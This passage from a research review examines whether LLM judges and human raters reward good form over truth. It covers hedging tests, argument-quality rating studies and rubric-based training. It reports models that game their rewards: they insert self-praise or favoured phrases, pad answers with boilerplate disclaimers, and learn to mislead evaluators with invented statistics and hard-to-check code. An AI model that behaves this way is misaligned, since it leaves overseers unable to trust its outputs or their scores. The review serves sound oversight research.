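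The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. A model told to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The study compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters who had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Listeners' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation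 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. For these listeners, then, a specific factual claim was about as convincing when false as when true, which makes it a form feature with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

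Confident wording doesn't explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer hedges than people did, but also fewer words of emphasis, and the advantage remained after adjusting for both. A rule that rewards hedging would do little about a system that persuades by making many specific claims.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for politics but less so for oversight, because a judge's verdict usually goes into training soon after the judge reads the argument.

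### What tasks with short answers leave out

Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, and they tend to choose clear questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This guarantees that the claims are well-posed, so the experiments provide little evidence about questions where people disagree about what would count as a right answer. Elasky and colleagues likewise describe scientific proposals and experimental design as untested.

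Short answers also tend to have short refutations. One failing input is enough to reject a program, and one quotation may settle a question about a story. Obfuscated arguments need many steps, and turns of 100 or 150 words leave little room for them. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a critic could find the flaw in a long research report.

Most of the debaters were also ordinary models told to argue a side, and hadn't been trained against the judge for thousands of rounds. Carro and colleagues note that their results concern average arguments, not the worst ones a debater could find. In the maths experiment, which did include such training, the judge without a critic soon became unreliable.

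This work includes almost no cases of judges rejecting a true claim because it was badly expressed. In nearly every debate, a fluent model argued for the right answer, and in many, an equally fluent model argued against it. No debater played someone who correctly says that the water level stays the same but can't explain why. To measure how often judges would reject such a person's answer, researchers have to keep the answer's content fixed and change only how well it is written.

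## Ratings of argument quality, and tests that change only the wording

Computational linguists study argument quality by having people score short texts, such as posts from online debate sites. Their scoring guidelines are among the most detailed attempts to define good form. Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues created the most commonly used taxonomy in 2017, drawing on theories of argument that go back to Aristotle. It has 15 scores: one for overall quality, three for its main dimensions and eleven for their parts.

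| Dimension | What its parts cover |
| --- | --- |
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion and give it enough support |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | The argument's clarity, order and emotional appeal, the suitability of its language, and how credible it makes the author look |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether the audience would accept the use of the argument, whether it helps to settle the issue, and whether it rebuts counterarguments |

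Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, apply the taxonomy to a post arguing that working for the common good can change the world. The post gives Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as examples. Wachsmuth and Werner consider its premises mostly acceptable and relevant, but leave open whether a few famous names are enough to support the conclusion.

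None of the 15 scores measures whether the conclusion is true. Truth affects the scores mainly through the acceptability of the premises, which depends on what the rater believes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the guideline for experts, under which a premise is acceptable if the rater thinks it is true or sees no reason to doubt that it may be. Under the paper's simpler version for students, raters judge only whether the reasons "could be true".

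A rater who knows no physics has no reason to doubt that sinking ice displaces more water, so the wrong answer to the ice puzzle would satisfy even the experts' guideline. The right answer ("it sort of fills itself back in") would probably get low scores for clarity and support.

### How much raters agree

In the original project, three experts scored 320 debate posts from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D/E, where D is how much the raters disagree and E is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wachsmuth and Werner report values from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report somewhat lower values for the same experts, from 0.17 to 0.45. The project's researchers had picked these three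 from a pool of seven because they agreed with one another in a pilot, so three experts chosen at random would probably agree less.

Raters sometimes disagree because they read a text differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a post on whether governments may censor speech. Its author claims to have no choice but to argue for censorship, and says that if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" says, there would be no need for firing squads. The post is a terrible defence of censorship but quite good satire. Three trained linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5.

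Clearer instructions help raters agree. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) cut the task from 15 scores to four and turned the other eleven into plain questions for raters to keep in mind. Crowdworkers' agreement with the original experts rose from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality and from 0.13 to 0.48 for reasonableness. On a new set of debate posts, though, agreement between crowdworkers and linguists was only 0.11 to 0.21.

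Raters also disagree when asked for a single overall verdict. Ng and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Gretz and colleagues that asked crowdworkers which arguments they would recommend to a friend preparing a speech. Average agreement was 0.12 on kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance. If raters recommend about half the arguments, that means two raters give the same verdict 56% of the time.

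Low agreement between raters limits how well a filter can work. The correlation between one rater's verdicts and the truth can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two raters' verdicts. If we treat kappa as the correlation between raters, the limit is √0.12, or about 0.35. If half the claims are true and the rater accepts half of them, at most 67% of the accepted claims will be true, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Averaging the verdicts of ten raters raises the limit on the correlation to about 0.76. But raters would reach these limits only if their verdicts had nothing in common except the truth, and averaging doesn't remove any bias they share.

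Length is one likely bias. Wachsmuth and Werner trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' scores. A model that used only measures of length was off by 0.36 points on average for the overall score, compared with 0.45 for always predicting the average score. A model that also used vocabulary, structure, evidence and other features did no better, at 0.37. A good argument may need some length, but Wachsmuth and Werner think this result casts doubt on the experts' scores.

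### Keeping the disagreements

Researchers usually average the raters' scores and treat the result as correct. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, argue for keeping each rater's score instead. They say argument quality has "no unequivocal ground truth", and that averaging hides minority views that may be just as valid. Of the 103 datasets they reviewed, only 24 include individual scores. For three datasets, researchers had removed raters who disagreed too often with the others.

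This argument works well for emotional appeal, where people can reasonably differ. It is weaker for factual claims, since the water in the glass either rises or doesn't. Romberg and colleagues accept that not all disagreement comes from subjectivity. Individual scores are still useful for factual claims, because researchers can see which raters were right once the answer is known. Removing the raters who disagree most with the others could remove the only one who noticed a mistake.

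### Judging plausibility instead of support

Raters may also answer a different question from the one in the guidelines. To judge cogency, they must decide whether the premises support the conclusion, which is separate from whether either is believable. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers explicitly asked people to evaluate the link between claims and reasons, but the participants judged plausibility instead. In another experiment, people who were asked for counterarguments mostly questioned the premises and ignored how well they supported the claim.

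A cogency score may therefore partly measure whether the rater already agreed. If so, raters would sometimes accept familiar mistakes and reject truths that surprise them. For example, one of the fallacies that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri used is "petting cats relieves stress, so cat owners are more easygoing than other people." A reader who finds both claims believable could easily miss that the second doesn't follow from the first.

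Telling raters to think harder may not help much. In Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri's experiment, 58 volunteers judged fallacies and reasonable arguments. Instructions to think analytically made them slower but didn't make them change their minds more often. Having raters score the believability of the premises and the strength of the argument separately is more promising, since it improved people's judgements in earlier research. A rubric could do this by giving each its own line.

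### Language models as raters

Language models give more consistent ratings than people, but this is partly because researchers compare several runs of one model with several different people. One person asked the same question three times would also give very similar answers. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now obsolete, rate the original debate posts. Three runs of the same model agreed at 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the model and prompt, while the experts agreed at 0.40 and students at 0.37.

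Even on posts where all the experts gave the same score, the models' agreement with them varied widely between dimensions. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about whether premises gave enough support, the part of cogency that depends most on reasoning. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' scores raised overall agreement from 0.40 to 0.50. But the first PaLM 2 rating lowered it to 0.37, so much of the later rise may only reflect PaLM 2's ratings agreeing with each other.

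Newer judges are still inconsistent when the choice is close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. On a harder version, where all six answers came from the same model, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People contradicted themselves on about a third of the hard pairs. Judge models contradicted themselves 16% less often when they wrote their own rubric before comparing answers.

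A judge can be consistent without being accurate, since one that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself. But among the 13 judge models that Feng and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to score higher on a benchmark that pairs correct answers with superficially appealing wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.80. Consistency is therefore a useful check on existing judges, but probably a poor training target, because a judge could easily achieve it by learning a simple bias.

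### Comparing ratings with the facts

The argument-quality projects mostly check ratings against other ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, came closer to checking ratings against the truth. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Most of the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. A separate group marked errors, including factual errors, in the same texts.

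Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The result for factual errors may understate how much raters care about facts, because the people marking errors missed some, and a text with an unnoticed error counted as accurate. But a developer who trains a model on overall scores has the same problem, since raters can't penalise errors they don't notice.

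Raters' general impression of an answer also affects their judgement of its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The researchers told raters to judge factual accuracy independently of the question, but raters still marked more factual errors in these answers.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared persuasiveness with truth more directly in trials of political chatbots. They found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

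### Hedges in arguments that changed minds

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, which gives researchers thousands of arguments with a record of whether each one persuaded someone. The record doesn't show whether the new opinion was better than the old one.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan and colleagues (2016) matched each reply that won a delta with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar words. Across 3,456 pairs, the winning replies contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". They were also longer, and choosing the longer opening reply would have identified the winner 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues cut both replies to the same length, the difference in hedges was no longer significant, but links to outside sources still predicted success.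 Length could therefore explain the original result for hedges, though this doesn't prove that hedges are useless, because cutting a reply can remove the passage that mattered.

Evidence on concessions, where a writer grants part of the other side's case, is mixed. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) found no sign that they made replies more persuasive, possibly because the forum's readers see them as routine politeness. In one of its three samples, they were less common in winning arguments. By contrast, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, found that concession and empathy were associated with more changes of mind, and head-on refutation with fewer. They had language models forecast, halfway through each discussion, whether someone's mind would change, and then tested whether the style of the replies improved the forecasts. The forecasts account for some of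 the differences between discussions, but people may also concede more when a conversation is already going well.

### Adding a hedge to a correct answer

Forum posts that differ in their hedges usually differ in other ways too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents EMBER, a set of tests that change the wording of an answer without changing its content. For one part, the researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") and one with an expression of confidence ("I am confident that..."). The researchers used phrases that language models often produce, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

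Five judge models saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer being judged, and decided whether that version was correct. The table shows how often they accepted answers that GPT-4 had originally written.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
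| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

Adding a hedge made four of the five judges stricter with both correct and wrong answers. It caused the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, to falsely reject nearly half of the correct answers. It also removed most of that judge's false passes, so if every answer had a hedge, a larger share of the answers it accepted would be correct.

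The problem is worse when only some writers hedge. Llama-3-8B accepted 53.2% of plain wrong answers but only 47.8% of hedged correct ones. If honest writers hedge and careless ones don't, its approval is slight evidence that an answer is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The same comparison for GPT-4o gives a ratio of about 4, so its approval would still be evidence that an answer is correct.

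Expressions of confidence usually made judges slightly stricter too, so the judges weren't simply rewarding confidence. They mostly preferred answers that expressed neither confidence nor uncertainty. Some of the penalty for hedging may come from hedges that sound like refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but...", which a judge may treat as no answer.

In another part of EMBER, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference answer. When only the correct response had a hedge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, Llama-3-70B's from 88.5% to 72.0% and GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%. When both responses had hedges, accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-70B had almost ignored hedges when it had a reference answer, so a judge that ignores hedges in one kind of test may not ignore them in another.

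Hedging could also make a judge favor the weaker of two models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

The wording had almost no effect on human judges. Nine people, in three groups of three, marked 100 answers to factual questions in plain, confident or hedged form. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. But they had the reference answer, so they only had to check whether each answer matched it.

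### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested people who had no reference answer, and the tone of an answer did affect their judgments. The researchers told models to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked errors in the answers. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

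Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers in the models' usual tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, which may be partly because better answers also sound more confident.

This experiment didn't hold content fixed as strictly as EMBER did. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. The researchers also checked the answers themselves, so their judgements may have been biased. The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers is still informative,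 since both groups read the same texts and the gap between them depended on the tone.

The two experiments suggest that tone influences people mainly when they can't easily check the facts. Testing how hedges affect human judges who have no reference answer would show this more clearly.

Both experiments used models several generations old. Larger judges generally coped better with hedges in EMBER, which suggests that current ones may cope better still. However, on factual questions, hedges swayed GPT-4o more than the smaller Llama-3-70B. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested newer models, from the Gemma 3 family, and found that adding "possibly" or "certainly" to a statement shifted their confidence in it. It is uncertain how much a hedge now counts against a correct answer, and this probably depends on the judge and the task.

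### Whether a model's hedges mean anything

A judge should take hedges into account if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but readers could still learn what it meant if the model always used it at about the same level of confidence.

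Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times. If two of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 80%. They averaged the confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a particular phrase. They did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

Within one set of questions, the models' average confidence was similar for different phrases, even though their confidence in individual sentences ranged from near 0% to near 100%. A phrase's meaning also changed between sets. GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its confidence in new sentences with that phrase by 11 percentage points on questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from other sets. A reader who learned from trivia questions how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" could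 therefore be badly misled on other sets of questions.

The order of the phrases seemed more stable, so a phrase that went with low confidence on one set usually did so on others. But much of this stability came from whether a sentence was hedged, rather than which hedge it used. When unhedged sentences were left out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

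Hedges also gave some information about accuracy, because the models' phrases generally expressed less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. This is limited evidence, since a model that makes the same mistake every time would have 100% confidence by this measure and no basis for hedging. The questions also had fairly short answers, so the results may not apply to long arguments.

Telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty made the phrases even harder to tell apart, although earlier research had found that this brought the model's hedges closer to how people read them. *Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of EMBER's list of phrases, examines how people rely on such wording, so hedges that sound right to readers but carry little information could do real harm. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports earlier experiments suggesting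 that models partly imitate their training text when they state their confidence. It also describes less obvious signs of confidence, such as giving details or mentioning expertise, which a rule that only counts phrases like "I'm not sure" would miss.

### What a rule about hedges would reward

Suppose a model at first hedges mostly on the answers it gets wrong. If the judge gives hedged answers lower scores, as most of EMBER's judges did, the model can raise its reward by dropping every hedge. If a rubric gives a point for expressing uncertainty, the model can raise its reward by hedging every answer. Either way, readers can no longer use the hedges to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, although a model that always hedges may look more honest.

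To keep hedges informative, their reward has to depend on whether the answer is right. One simple scheme uses these points:

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | +1 | −2 |
| Hedged answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If a model is 90% sure, a plain answer earns 0.7 points on average and a hedged one earns 0.4, so the model should not hedge. At 60%, a plain answer loses 0.2 points on average and a hedged one earns 0.1, so it should hedge. The two are equal at 75%. Under this scheme, a hedge means the model is less than 75% sure, and hedging everything or nothing gives a lower average score than hedging only below that threshold.

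Like the logarithmic score for debaters, this works only if someone knows the right answers. A habit learned on questions with known answers may not carry over to others, since Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a model's hedges often changed from one set of questions to another. Testing on kinds of questions not used in training would show whether the hedges still meant the same thing.

Researchers could test judges similarly by giving them two versions of the same answers, without a reference answer. One version would hedge the answers the model was least sure of, and the other would hedge the same number of answers chosen at random. A judge that uses hedges well should be more accurate with the first version, provided it can learn from feedback that the hedges in the second are uninformative. A judge that marks down every hedge equally would be reacting only to the wording.

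## Training experiments that reward models for well-formed answers

Wording tests like EMBER measure how a judge reacts to answers not adapted to it. Training is a harder test because it adapts the model's answers to the judge. If the judge slightly favors answers that open with a certain phrase, a fixed test shows a small error, but thousands of training updates could put that phrase in every answer.

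Most of the rubric experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which can magnify a slight preference. It compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question and updates the model according to the answer's advantage, A:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight equally good answers open with a phrase the judge likes, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58, whether the phrase adds a hundredth of a point or a whole point to the reward.

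In practice a judge's scores also vary at random, so exact ties are less common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores tends to average out over many updates, but bias favours the same features every time. Optimisation exploits the bias when a model can raise its score more easily by adding a favoured feature than by improving its answer. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias in a model's answers rises while their average quality stays level or falls. By this definition, a run in which both rise isn't reward hacking, although its scores would still overstate the model's progress.

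In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge became unreliable without a critic, even though each reward was the average of eight verdicts. This may be because averaging verdicts reduces only the noise in them.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the same thing can happen with human judges. They trained one model to choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable substitute because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

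The team then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
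| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before training, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

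In the reading task, the trained model's wrong arguments had better form than the untrained model's. They defended one side consistently, hid their faulty reasoning better and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs had worse form, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to read them and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but people could easily find its mistake. A model trained for approval therefore learns to make errors that the judges' checks miss, whether or not its answers are well formed.

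Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for correct answers alone. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward did not encourage the model to explain its answers well. Evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving, so some correct answers were probably rejected. In maths, Kirchner and colleagues likewise found that a reward for correctness alone made solutions harder to check.

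The models had only about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators had only a few minutes and might have caught more mistakes with more time, though developers also collect many preference ratings from people in a hurry.

### Rewards for form alone

The arguments in the reading task mixed good form with invented evidence. To isolate form, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a rubric reward. Qwen3-4B, the model they trained, received an extra 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for its own answer. The tasks came from a set of instructions and from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The team recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the model began to optimize for the bonus instead.

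Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and layout in the medical ones. In these two cases, the model may have rarely produced the feature by chance, giving training little opportunity to reinforce it.

In the instruction tasks, hacking began after 116 steps for the favoured words, 301 for layout and 478 for self-praise. It began sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training, though six runs are too few to establish this pattern. If it holds, it is a problem for designers of form filters, who usually include a feature because it correlates with quality.

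Layout also spread more slowly than the other features once hacking had begun. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. This fits the earlier argument that a feature stays informative longer if it is hard to fake.

The models trained with a bonus scored lower on tests of the skill they were meant to learn. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the model trained on instruction tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. A second judge may therefore miss the damage if it has similar preferences. Wang and colleagues used a large bonus, equal to their rubric threshold for a successful answer, so hidden biases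 in ordinary judges may have weaker effects.

Self-praise also appears without a bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes rubric-trained models whose answers include claims that they are correct or satisfy the rubric, and judges that can give such answers high scores. The paper checks these scores by having a judge re-mark the answers with instructions to ignore the claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credits. It also finds that after 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric can't rank tied answers, so any other part of the reward, such as a length penalty, determines which ones the model learns from.

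Phrases that sound candid can spread in the same way. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful, but a phrase used in nearly every answer is as uninformative as a hedge used in all of them.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only the form of its responses, measured by citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

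Responses had a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words), and the answer came last. The reward for length continued up to about 308 words, which was more than would fit, so the model filled the available space and the limit often cut off the answer. The missing answers therefore don't show that the model learned to avoid committing to one. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it answered only about 35 questions. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it could still answer.

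Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether the case names in the trained model's citations looked plausible. In a separate set of responses, every case name they extracted passed. This test can't establish whether a case exists, which requires searching a legal database.

### Credit for things an answer doesn't contain

Developers use rubrics partly to prevent such tricks, since a judge with a list of specific criteria should be less able to reward a good general impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works. Their reward formula extends the weighted share that Gunjal and colleagues used, so that it can also include penalties:

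R = [Σ⁺ w·g + Σ⁻ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|

The judge sets g to 1 if a criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Σ⁺ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe things an answer should have, and Σ⁻ sums over those with negative weights, which describe things it should avoid. But every weight in the training rubrics was positive, so even criteria about errors were worded positively, as in "contains no medically incorrect statements".

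The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The judge during training, which they call a verifier, was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of criteria in both fields.

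Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, no panel member would have credited about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. On HealthBench, the score of the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached about 32% and stayed there.

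The panel can be wrong too. On criteria that human experts had marked, the strong verifier and the panel members matched the experts about equally well, with macro-F1 scores around 80%. The weak verifier scored about 75%. Most of the weak verifier's extra credits are therefore probably mistakes, but some of the 15% to 21% may be mistakes by the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by type. In 36% of them, the verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, such as naming a recommended treatment without the required comparison. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or general topic in place of the exact claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

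*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

To test how much such credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a judge had marked as correct. They had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied a particular criterion but keep the generic statements. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges credited the criterion in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Compared with deleting generic statements, deleting the required content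 lowered the rate by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

According to Fan and Yoon, the judges gave credit for empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. This is direct evidence that a rubric with specific criteria can still select answers by their form. The figures may be somewhat high, because GPT-5.5 might not have removed every trace of the required content.

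### Rubrics that leave out mistakes

Training with a verifier that applies a rubric accurately can still make a model worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

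| Score without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Examples are "lists at least three symptoms" and "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider". Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It's easy to list the facts a good answer should include, but impossible to list every way an answer might be wrong or padded.

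During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding problems that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The extra mistakes therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims, whereas the political chatbots' claims also became less accurate.

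As one example, Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can meet safety criteria by appending "boilerplate disclaimers". Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the safety score fell slightly when the panel judged without the rubric. The paper doesn't measure how many of the added disclaimers were empty, and some may have been useful warnings.

Multiplying each category's improvement by its weight shows that criteria about facts contributed about 75% of the rise in rubric scores, safety disclaimers 22% and style 5%. (Criteria about avoiding problems slightly reduced the total.) This result therefore mainly shows the effect of incomplete rubrics, whereas the experiments with self-praise and legal jargon show the effect of form. Even a judge that understood every answer perfectly would reward a model for adding relevant facts if the rubric didn't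 adequately penalize padding or mistakes.

The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the difference. Judges working without the rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score long answers with several errors below short, accurate ones. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the original model's shorter answers. A comparison by doctors with no instructions about length would be more convincing. The team also ran each training set-up only once, and didn't test whether a rubric with more weight on avoiding errors would have prevented the decline.

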